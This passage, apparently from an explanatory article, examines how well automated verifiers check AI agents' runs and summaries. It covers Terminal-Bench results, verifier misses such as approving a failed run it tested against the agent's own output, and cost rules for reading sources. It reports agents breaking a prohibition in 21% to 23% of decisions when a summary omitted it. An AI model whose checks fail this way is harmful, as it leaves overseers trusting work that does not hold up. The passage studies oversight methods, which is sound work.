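Sun and colleagues tested the verifier on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 command-line tasks. The verifier had to pick the best run for each task and succeeded on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a method that used the same model to score the written records. The scoring method's developers had reported about 78 with a different model. Only 36 tasks had both successful and failed runs. On those, the verifier succeeded on 30 and the scoring method on 24, or about 28 in its developers' results.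 A choice counted as correct if any of the runs tied for first place was successful, so a developer who needed a single answer might do somewhat worse.

In two of the six misses, the system approved a failed run because it had tested the result against the agent's own output. In two more, it rejected the only successful run because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, the necessary tests couldn't run.

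When a working agent could consult the verifier before finishing, it solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks instead of 63, and 45 of 50 security tasks instead of 37. But it took about ten times as long, and Sun and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that spent the same extra computing on its own work. One recorded run took about three minutes and cost two cents to produce. Checking it took tens of minutes, and they don't give the dollar cost of the checking.

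### What the summary leaves out

Like tracing, selective verification can't find a caveat that is missing from the summary, such as the age limit in the drug trial. The system by Wang and colleagues has the same weakness, because it can discard an unimportant fact but can't recover one that nobody listed.

An upstream error can also remove an option before the final text is written. Bansal and colleagues show that checking only the students who end up with a school place can miss a false claim that changed the outcome, because a student may use the claim to displace someone at one school and still finish with no place. Similarly, a research agent might reject a cheaper supplier because of a false report about its security. If the final summary compares only the remaining suppliers, nobody checking it will see the false report, so the check has to happen when the agent drops the option.

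One remedy is to give an agent the source and the decision, and ask what in the source would change that decision. This check has its own version of the rule. If $m$ is the chance that the summary lacks a caveat that would change the decision, and $d$ the chance that the agent finds it, the reading pays when

$$d\,m\,L>c.$$

Suppose one summary in 50 omits such a caveat, and the agent finds half of these omissions by reading the source. For the $10,000 contract, reading the source is then worth an expected $100. A 100,000-token source costs about 40 cents to read at the Opus price, so reading it is worthwhile for any decision with more than about $40 at stake. The estimate of $d$ may be optimistic. With the annual reports, asking models about a specific risk made them take it into account, but the researchers already knew which risk to ask about.

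Another remedy is to list what the decision requires before reading the summary, as Agent-as-a-Verifier does with its tasks. For the contract, the list might include the price, the notice period and who owns the firm's data. If the summary doesn't mention the notice period, the agent knows to look for it in the source. The agent will still miss anything nobody thought to list.

An agent can also find a missing caveat by opening the source of a claim that supports the plan, if it reads the surrounding text. In one version of Nakayashiki's experiment, the note about the discount kept the discount's good results but left out the prohibition. Agents opened the note's source in 67% to 73% of episodes, about three times as often as when the note stated the prohibition. Even so, 21% to 23% of their decisions violated the prohibition when it was still in force.

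A developer can estimate $m$ by giving the downstream agent the full source in a random sample of cases, measuring how often its decision changes, and subtracting how often it changes when the agent rereads the same text. For company filings with plain summaries, the difference was 24.5 percentage points. Some of those changes may have been improvements. A filing of 8,000 tokens costs about three cents to read, so for any sizeable decision, reading it would be cheaper than working out which claims in the summary to check.
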